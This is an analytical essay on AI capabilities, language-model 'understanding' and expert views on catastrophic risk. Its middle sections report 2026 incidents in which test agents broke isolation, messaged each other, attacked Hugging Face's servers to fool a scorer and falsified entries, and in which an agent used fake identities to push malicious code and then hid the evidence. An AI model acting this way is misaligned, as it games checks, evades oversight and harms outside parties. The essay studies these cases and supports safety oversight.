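Scientific American describes an AI agent as a model connected to tools that acts over many steps by itself. Testers have been measuring what such agents can do, and in July 2026 hundreds of them attacked another company's servers without being told to. This evidence bears directly on the capability claim, and gathering it doesn't require looking inside a network. Once we have it, probes and interventions add much less to a risk estimate than they otherwise would.

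### Three measured abilities

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. The 50% time horizon, as defined in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. If $h$ is this horizon, the probability of success on a task of length $t$ is roughly

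$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $b$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $b$ were 1, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of four-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes. A long horizon is therefore compatible with frequent failure.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 60 minutes, and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, at 320 minutes. In March, METR issued a correction that lowered recent figures by up to 20%. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

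The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changes as task length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress, but not the later progress, less impressive than it looked.

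METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities AI research requires are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did less well on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

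FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI. When the set launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two percentages come from different versions of the test, because Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026, which left 43 problems in Tier 4.

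ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best model scored 0.5% when the test appeared in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software the foundation uses to compare models. Astra scored 99.9% with software that includes features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. Only the 62.7% score can be fairly compared with other models' scores, but the difference between Astra's two scores supports Lin's point that claims about ability should specify the whole deployed system.

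### Limits overtaken and complaints that survive

If the capability claim is true, language models should fail wherever their training text contains nothing close to the answer. The mathematics and ARC-AGI-3 results are strong evidence that this is not a general limit. A system that could only continue familiar text should also go wrong long before finishing a task that takes a skilled person two working days.

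Training on benchmark problems could explain part of some scores. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, so benchmark scores can also understate what models can do. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed.

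The complaint about reliability has held up best. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that agents there manage much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly than METR's trend predicts. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable detail. His evidence is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on benchmarks alone, but it concerns how fast agents are improving at messy work, and he calls their abilities impressive.

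### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside view, based on six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research.

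The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and the test's creators think 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into as intended. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it applies to public products. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

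Agents given apparently impossible tasks found ways to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents then gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network, and an alert on 19 July led staff to investigate. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

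Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours, the agents had found a shortcut to the correct answers, but they inferred from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

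The investigators also used AI to sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were classed as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators had little time to check the sorting. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions. Neither account describes hostility towards Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own analysis as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

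Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, added that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and wrote, "We should continue." A few refused to join. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries agents had falsified. All the examples the investigators found were small experiments, and the agents that gave a reason for tampering said it was to trick the scorer.

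OpenAI identified four causes in the models' behaviour: they cheated to earn rewards, persisted at seemingly impossible tasks, communicated without authorisation, and were ready to adopt goals from other agents. Training had reinforced this kind of cheating, which had become more common during a run that contributed to the research model. This fits Bengio and colleagues' view that rewards are one source of dangerous goals.

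Control also failed for ordinary organisational reasons. A team at OpenAI had noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with the consequences in July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI has monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This supports Kempt and Lavie's point that written reasoning makes oversight easier as long as it stays legible.

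The outside investigation had limits too. Wijk and colleagues could not question the research model, and the transcripts were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Fake identities in a British test

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed an incident in its own testing. It had run a security challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run.

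In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used several fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. It has found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the most the models could do. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they had not broken out of anything. AISI hadn't told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge look unsolvable by permitted means. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed.

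### One incident in two vocabularies

The investigators describe agents as pursuing goals and trying to deceive people. A defender of the parrot view would object to these terms, but one can describe the British incident without them.

A language model was given a security challenge and generated text token by token. Software ran any commands in its output and added the results to the text. Earlier training had made the model more likely to produce text that completes tasks. In this run, the output included a harmful change to a public program, registrations for accounts under invented names, and comments from those accounts supporting the change. After a public objection was added to the text, the model generated further commands that edited the earlier activity to look harmless.

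Described in terms of beliefs and desires, an agent wanted to solve a challenge and thought that slipping its own code into a public program would help. It posed as several people to trick the maintainer. When someone confronted it, it hid the evidence of what it had done and considered starting again under a new name.

The code and the messages to the maintainer are the same under both descriptions. If the maintainer had approved the change, it would have reached the same computers. The messages could have deceived the maintainer even if the agent meant nothing by them. Human review, narrower internet access and live monitoring would work equally well under either description.

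Whether we describe an agent as pursuing a goal or as predicting text, we should expect it to look for another route when one is blocked. The text-prediction account implies this because training that favours completing tasks will also favour commands that get round an obstacle. Something like this happened at OpenAI, where staff rebuilt an overloaded system in early July and thereby wiped the agents' messages. By 8 July, agents in the new tests had set up another message board. We would expect only a network limited to repeating familiar sequences to stop, and that limit is a claim about mechanism that the word "prediction" doesn't imply.

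According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask which "motives" drove the behaviour and how training produced them. Someone who rejects talk of motives can instead ask which features of the training and the prompt made the harmful commands probable. Both questions lead to the remedies OpenAI has chosen, which include rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken and teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

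The facts about harm and prevention are therefore the same under both descriptions, but each can mislead by what it emphasizes. Calling the system a deceitful agent can distract from the people who gave it internet access and switched off the filters. AISI accepts that this choice contributed to the incident. If the system is described as only predicting text, it can seem enough to fix the one weakness it happened to exploit in the last run.

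### Novices in a biology laboratory

Misuse requires a model that helps someone do harm, and the best trial of this in biology found little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models with the safety filters off.

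Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three tasks in the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

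The trial is good evidence that a model's high scores on biology tests needn't translate into practical help for beginners, but weaker evidence that the help was negligible. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core sequence, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also tested models from mid-2025 with novices who had four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

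### How much AI speeds up AI research

Slow progress in AI research would also limit alarm, because it would give people more time to improve safeguards. For a while the figures seemed to offer some reassurance. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, which fell short of claiming a doubling. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

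METR then examined Anthropic's internal data and published a higher estimate on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. On the simplest reading, AI alone would have raised the speed to 1.8 times the earlier rate (1 + 0.8 × 1). A doubling due to AI is still unproven, but well within the range.

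The estimate could be too high or too low. It relies on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress, but further automation could speed up research more. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The September figure is now less reassuring than it was.

### What incidents in tests leave open

The July incidents contain small examples of all four premises of the risk argument. The agents were capable, they spent several days adapting their methods to reach an outcome, the outcome was not what their developers wanted, and people were slow to stop them. The incidents do not establish that the premises hold on the scale a catastrophe would require.

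The agents' aims came from the test or from other agents working on it. The reports contain no evidence that they pursued the same aims in unrelated work, as a lasting goal would require. Wijk and colleagues did not assess whether the agents would have done more severe harm in other circumstances, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. The agents also met little opposition. OpenAI's agents operated for days before anyone there noticed, and a single careful maintainer was enough to stop the worst British attempt. A system that tried to take lasting control would face people who knew about it and were trying to shut it down.

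The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but less so about developers' own research, where the safeguards were missing. AISI can't yet say how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

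The number of runs is also too small to reveal anything about rare events. If an event doesn't occur in $n$ independent runs, its probability per run could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

AISI found no harm from any of its 122 runs, so this upper limit is about 2.4%. At that rate, a million runs would include 24,000 harmful ones. The test can't distinguish that rate from zero, and it can't show what share of harmful runs, if any, would end in a catastrophe.

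## What researchers believe about understanding and about risk

If evidence of world models were a strong reason to fear catastrophe, researchers who think language models understand should be more worried than those who don't. Surveys and the positions of the best-known people in the debate provide a partial check on this.

### Language researchers in 2022

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked the same researchers about both understanding and risk in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of people working in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Bowman, who had warned his colleagues about understating what models could do, was one of the organisers. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT appeared. The results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main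 venues in three years, roughly 5% of everyone who met that condition.

Just over half of respondents (51%) agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". This claim is about what is possible, so a person could accept it and still regard every model of 2022 as a parrot. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from images or sensors, which fits the exemption Bender and Koller made for such systems.

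Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should use it. Two people who agreed may therefore have had different things in mind, such as an internal map of places and a grasp of what speakers intend.

Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Someone who put the probability at 1% might well call that plausible. Some respondents commented that they would have accepted a milder comparison. Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because people choose the training data and where to deploy the system. Someone with this objection could disagree with the statement and still be very worried about what people will do with AI.

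### The missing correlation

Michael and colleagues calculated the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between answers to each pair of questions. They don't give the correlation between understanding and catastrophe in their text or tables, but it isn't among the 20 strongest they list for questions on different topics. The weakest of those is 0.28, so the missing figure should lie between about −0.28 and 0.28.

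That range is wider than it sounds. If a share $a$ of people accept one statement, a share $b$ accept another, and the correlation between the two yes-or-no answers is $r$, the share who accept both is

$$ab + r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

With $a = 0.51$, $b = 0.36$ and $r = 0.28$, about 25% would accept both claims. Catastrophe would seem plausible to 49% of those who thought models could understand, and to 22% of the rest. At $r = -0.28$, these percentages would roughly swap. The calculation is approximate because the survey used a finer scale than yes and no. Still, the published figures rule out only a strong link and are consistent with a moderate one in either direction.

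Belief that models could understand had a correlation of 0.42 with belief that recent progress was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence, which in turn correlated positively with finding a catastrophe plausible. These two correlations don't establish that belief in understanding also correlates positively with finding a catastrophe plausible. Two positive correlations guarantee that the third is positive only if their squares add up to more than 1, so the second would have to exceed 0.91, far above any figure Michael and colleagues report.

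They also looked for groups of opinions that varied together. The most prominent group combined the belief that language models can understand language with enthusiasm for larger models and little concern about their carbon footprint. The belief that a catastrophe is plausible appeared in another group, which they named "deep learning pessimism", and was not among the first group's five main components. The pessimism group also included the views that most NLP research is dubious science and that work on explaining models is on the wrong track. The first group accounts for only 12% of the variation in the answers and the other for 5%, so they are a poor guide to any individual's views. Still, they suggest that some respondents worried about AI because they thought poorly of the field's methods.

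Differences between men and women also count against a simple link between believing that models can understand language and finding a catastrophe plausible. Men were more likely than women to think a text-only model could understand language (58% against 37%), but 46% of women found a catastrophe plausible, compared with 36% of all respondents. These group averages can't show whether the same individuals held both views. Respondents' expectations of their own field were a clearer predictor. Of those who thought NLP would have a good effect on the world, 32% found a catastrophe plausible, against 60% of those who thought it wouldn't.

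The sample was also skewed. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of members of the field's professional association, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter. Because 61% of American respondents accepted that models could understand, compared with 31% of Europeans, the overall figure of 51% is probably too high for the field at the time. Michael and colleagues also suspect that some answers show which camp respondents belong to as much as what they believe.

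### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and 111, about one in ten, replied. They rated nine statements, which Field based on the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers. He used Claude, a language model, to extract the objections.

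None of the nine statements mentions understanding or internal models of the world. Language models came up in Field's open questions, but evidently understanding was not among the main objections that the interviews produced. The statements that did produce the strongest pattern were these:

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
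| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

People who accepted one of the first three statements tended to accept the others, and Field calls this outlook "AI as controllable tool". The last two belong to the opposite outlook, "AI as uncontrollable agent". So the camps differed on whether AI systems will have goals and whether people can stop them, which are the premises about goal-directedness and control.

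The survey statement closest to the capability claim was that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 27% agreed. Safety researchers rated the statement 3.57 on a five-point scale, against 2.40 for academics, so people with a higher opinion of current methods may also worry more. But the sample included only about ten safety researchers, and most came through the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

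One respondent, when asked about misconceptions, wrote that current language models have "a broad understanding" but no motivations or objectives of their own. Another thought the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models. If this respondent is right, the parrot debate is largely irrelevant to the risk, because the systems people fear might work differently from language models.

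Field stresses familiarity with safety research. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard the phrase "instrumental convergence" or had only heard it. The phrase refers to the idea that agents with very different aims will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Respondents more familiar with the idea were somewhat less likely to think the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments, but the correlation could also arise because people who already worry have more reason to read about the subject. A correlation of this size also accounts for only about 5% of the variation.

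His survey also included a small experiment relevant to whether an article about AI can change an expert's mind. Each participant read one of four texts, either an ordinary news story or one of three warnings about technology, and then rated the nine statements again. Participants became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to attribute to the reading. None of the texts was about world models, so a good account of Othello-GPT might change opinions more, though there is no particular reason to expect it.

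### Questions that would change forecasters' minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Josh Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a more intensive study, which asked people directly what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions.

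Participants read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks. At the start, the concerned group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. An existential catastrophe here meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This is much narrower than the usual meaning of catastrophe in most of this debate, which includes loss of control or mass death. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed so much.

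The participants also proposed events that might change their estimates of the risk. Most of these events would be settled by 2030. For each one, participants stated how likely it was and what their estimate would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each event by how much a person could expect to learn from its outcome, as a percentage of what they would learn from knowing for certain whether the feared outcome will occur. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 25% thinks an event has a one in five chance of happening, and would move to 6.2% if it did and to 29.7% if it didn't. That event scores about 5%, which was typical of the highest-scoring event for a concerned participant.

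The table gives the median score in each group for the questions that mattered most, along with one about ability.

| Event | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth above 15% in a year (by 2070) | 8.93% | 0.02% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about AI risk | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| War between major powers | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
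| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Progress in technologies that could cause extinction | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 0.29% | 0.00% |

(Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend.) The full list has 37 entries, and none of the labels refers to understanding or world models. The row on mathematics is relevant because, according to the capability claim, a parrot can't solve new problems. The median sceptic expected to learn nothing about the risk from whether AI solved such problems. In the concerned group, the median estimate of the risk would be slightly lower if AI solved them by 2030 (20%) than if it didn't (23.75%).

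The reason seems to be that both groups had already rejected the capability claim about future systems. A discovery that persuades people of AI's potential would therefore change the gap between them very little. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that by 2100 AI would surpass people's mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. Even if all the risk in both groups' estimates came from futures with AI this powerful, becoming certain of such a future would raise the sceptics' estimate only from 0.12% to 0.12/0.9, or about 0.13%, and the concerned group's from 20% to about 23%.

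According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned and sceptical groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in everything that matters, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the risk were much closer, at 40% and 30% respectively, when they considered the next thousand years and included a wider range of very bad outcomes.

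They also trusted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds. If METR or a similar group found an AI system that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, their median estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Before the study ended, they gave such a finding a 1% chance of happening by 2030. The incidents of July 2026 are much closer than a successful probe to the evidence they had in mind, although agents breaking out of a test is not the same as surviving an attempt to shut them down.

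One concerned participant did discuss internal mechanisms, but she drew the opposite conclusion to Louis Rosenberg's. She expected AI systems to reproduce human behaviour in training without "the internal processes that give rise to that behavior in humans", and therefore to do unintended things in new situations. In her argument, the danger comes from this hidden difference, so evidence that models think as people do would be reassuring.

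With only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, the study can't show how common either view is. The conditional forecasts are also unstable. Asked to suppose that AI had caused two deadly incidents of increasing size, the concerned group gave a median estimate of existential catastrophe of 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, and 17% when they spent an hour on much the same question. The low scores for particular questions are therefore less reliable than the broad finding that the two groups agreed about AI's eventual abilities but still differed more than a hundredfold about the risk.

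### Four combinations

Belief or disbelief in understanding can go with acceptance or rejection of extreme risk, which makes four combinations. Prominent researchers hold all of them.

| Person | Do language models understand? | View of extreme risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Yes | Grave: in December 2024 he gave a 10–20% chance of human extinction within three decades | Less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones |
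| Andrew Ng | Yes, to some extent | In June 2023 he did not see how AI could cause extinction | He thinks systems are controllable, and useful against other dangers |
| Gary Marcus | Very little; in 2025 he wrote that they lack robust world models | Serious | Companies deploy unreliable systems widely, with weak regulation |
| Emily Bender | No | Rejects talk of extinction, most recently at length in a 2025 book, *The AI Con* | It distracts from harm that people and companies do now |
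| Yann LeCun | Not adequately | Put the risk below 1% in 2023 | Designers can build safe objectives into future systems |

Hinton and Ng are the most useful pair to compare because they discussed the matter with each other. In his letter *Does AI Understand the World?*, Ng writes that understanding is a question for philosophy because there is no agreed test for it. He still credits language models with some understanding, citing Othello-GPT and the ability of a model fine-tuned to follow instructions in English to follow them in other languages. He adds that he and Hinton had recently agreed that language models understand the world.

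After that conversation, in June 2023, Ng said publicly that agreeing on technical questions like this one would help researchers move towards a consensus on risk. He and Hinton agreed that models understand, but they continued to differ about risk. That December, Ng described trying to get GPT-4 to destroy humanity. He gave it a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, asked it to reduce carbon emissions, and could not trick it into using the command. Hinton kept warning that systems more intelligent than people may take control. Ng was testing whether a 2023 model would kill people in pursuit of a goal, while Hinton is worried about whether people could stop a much more capable model. Both questions remain open even if models understand.

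Marcus holds the reverse of Ng's position. In 2025 he complained that language models can recite the rules of chess and still make illegal moves, which he takes as a sign that they have no dependable model of the board. Karvonen's network shows that a transformer can have one, but it was trained only on chess, so it doesn't settle whether a general chatbot does. In 2023 Marcus argued that the pressing danger came from mediocre AI that was unreliable but widely used, with growing access to the world. On this view, better world models might lower some risks by making systems more dependable.

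Bender and LeCun both reject predictions of extinction but have little else in common. Marcus signed a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* to support its claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks. Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell replied within days. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but objected that fearmongering about imaginary powerful minds overshadowed these proposals. They argued that the harm comes from the people and companies that build and deploy automated systems, who exploit workers, take data without permission and concentrate power, and they wanted regulators to address it.

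This reply is mainly about who is responsible, so someone could accept every world-model experiment and still agree with most of it. But it also treats powerful AI minds as a fantasy, so its rejection of extinction risk depends partly on a claim about what AI can do. Evidence of what agents can now do is relevant to that claim.

LeCun's rejection of AI risk doesn't depend on language models lacking understanding. He thinks they understand the physical world too poorly to reach human-level intelligence, and he left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds systems with better world models. He therefore expects future machines to understand far more than today's, and believes that designers can keep them under control with objectives and guardrails. If an experiment convinced him that language models already had good world models, he would have to revise his opinion of them, but he would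 still have the same reason for optimism about risk.

Five public figures aren't a representative sample, and people become well known in this debate partly because they hold firm or unusual views. These five show that an informed person can hold one of the two beliefs without the other, but not how common that is. Their risk estimates are also less precise than they look. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts Hinton at about 50%, well above the 10–20% he gave the BBC, and calls all such figures "guesstimates".

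### What the warnings rely on

Some writers connect understanding and risk. In 2026 the journalist Robert Wright combined an account of how AI thinks with a warning about it, much as Louis Rosenberg did. Groups of researchers have usually started their warnings with something other than how AI thinks.

The best-known statement on AI risk, from May 2023, is one sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and it gives no evidence. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Bengio, Hinton and others published in *Science* in 2024, argues that AI could lead to large-scale misuse and a loss of human control, because its abilities are growing quickly and companies are building systems that act and pursue goals by themselves. The argument does not assume that these systems understand anything.

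The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts chaired by Bengio, is more cautious. In its February summary, the group judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Both observations are based on how systems behave.

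To recognise a test, a model needs some representation of its situation, and evidence from inside the model can reveal things about that representation that behaviour alone can't. In the blackmail scenario, for example, only the internal evidence revealed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it treated the scenario as fiction. Such a finding bears on risk because it affects whether a safety test can be trusted, and it matters just as much to someone who never believed the model was a parrot.
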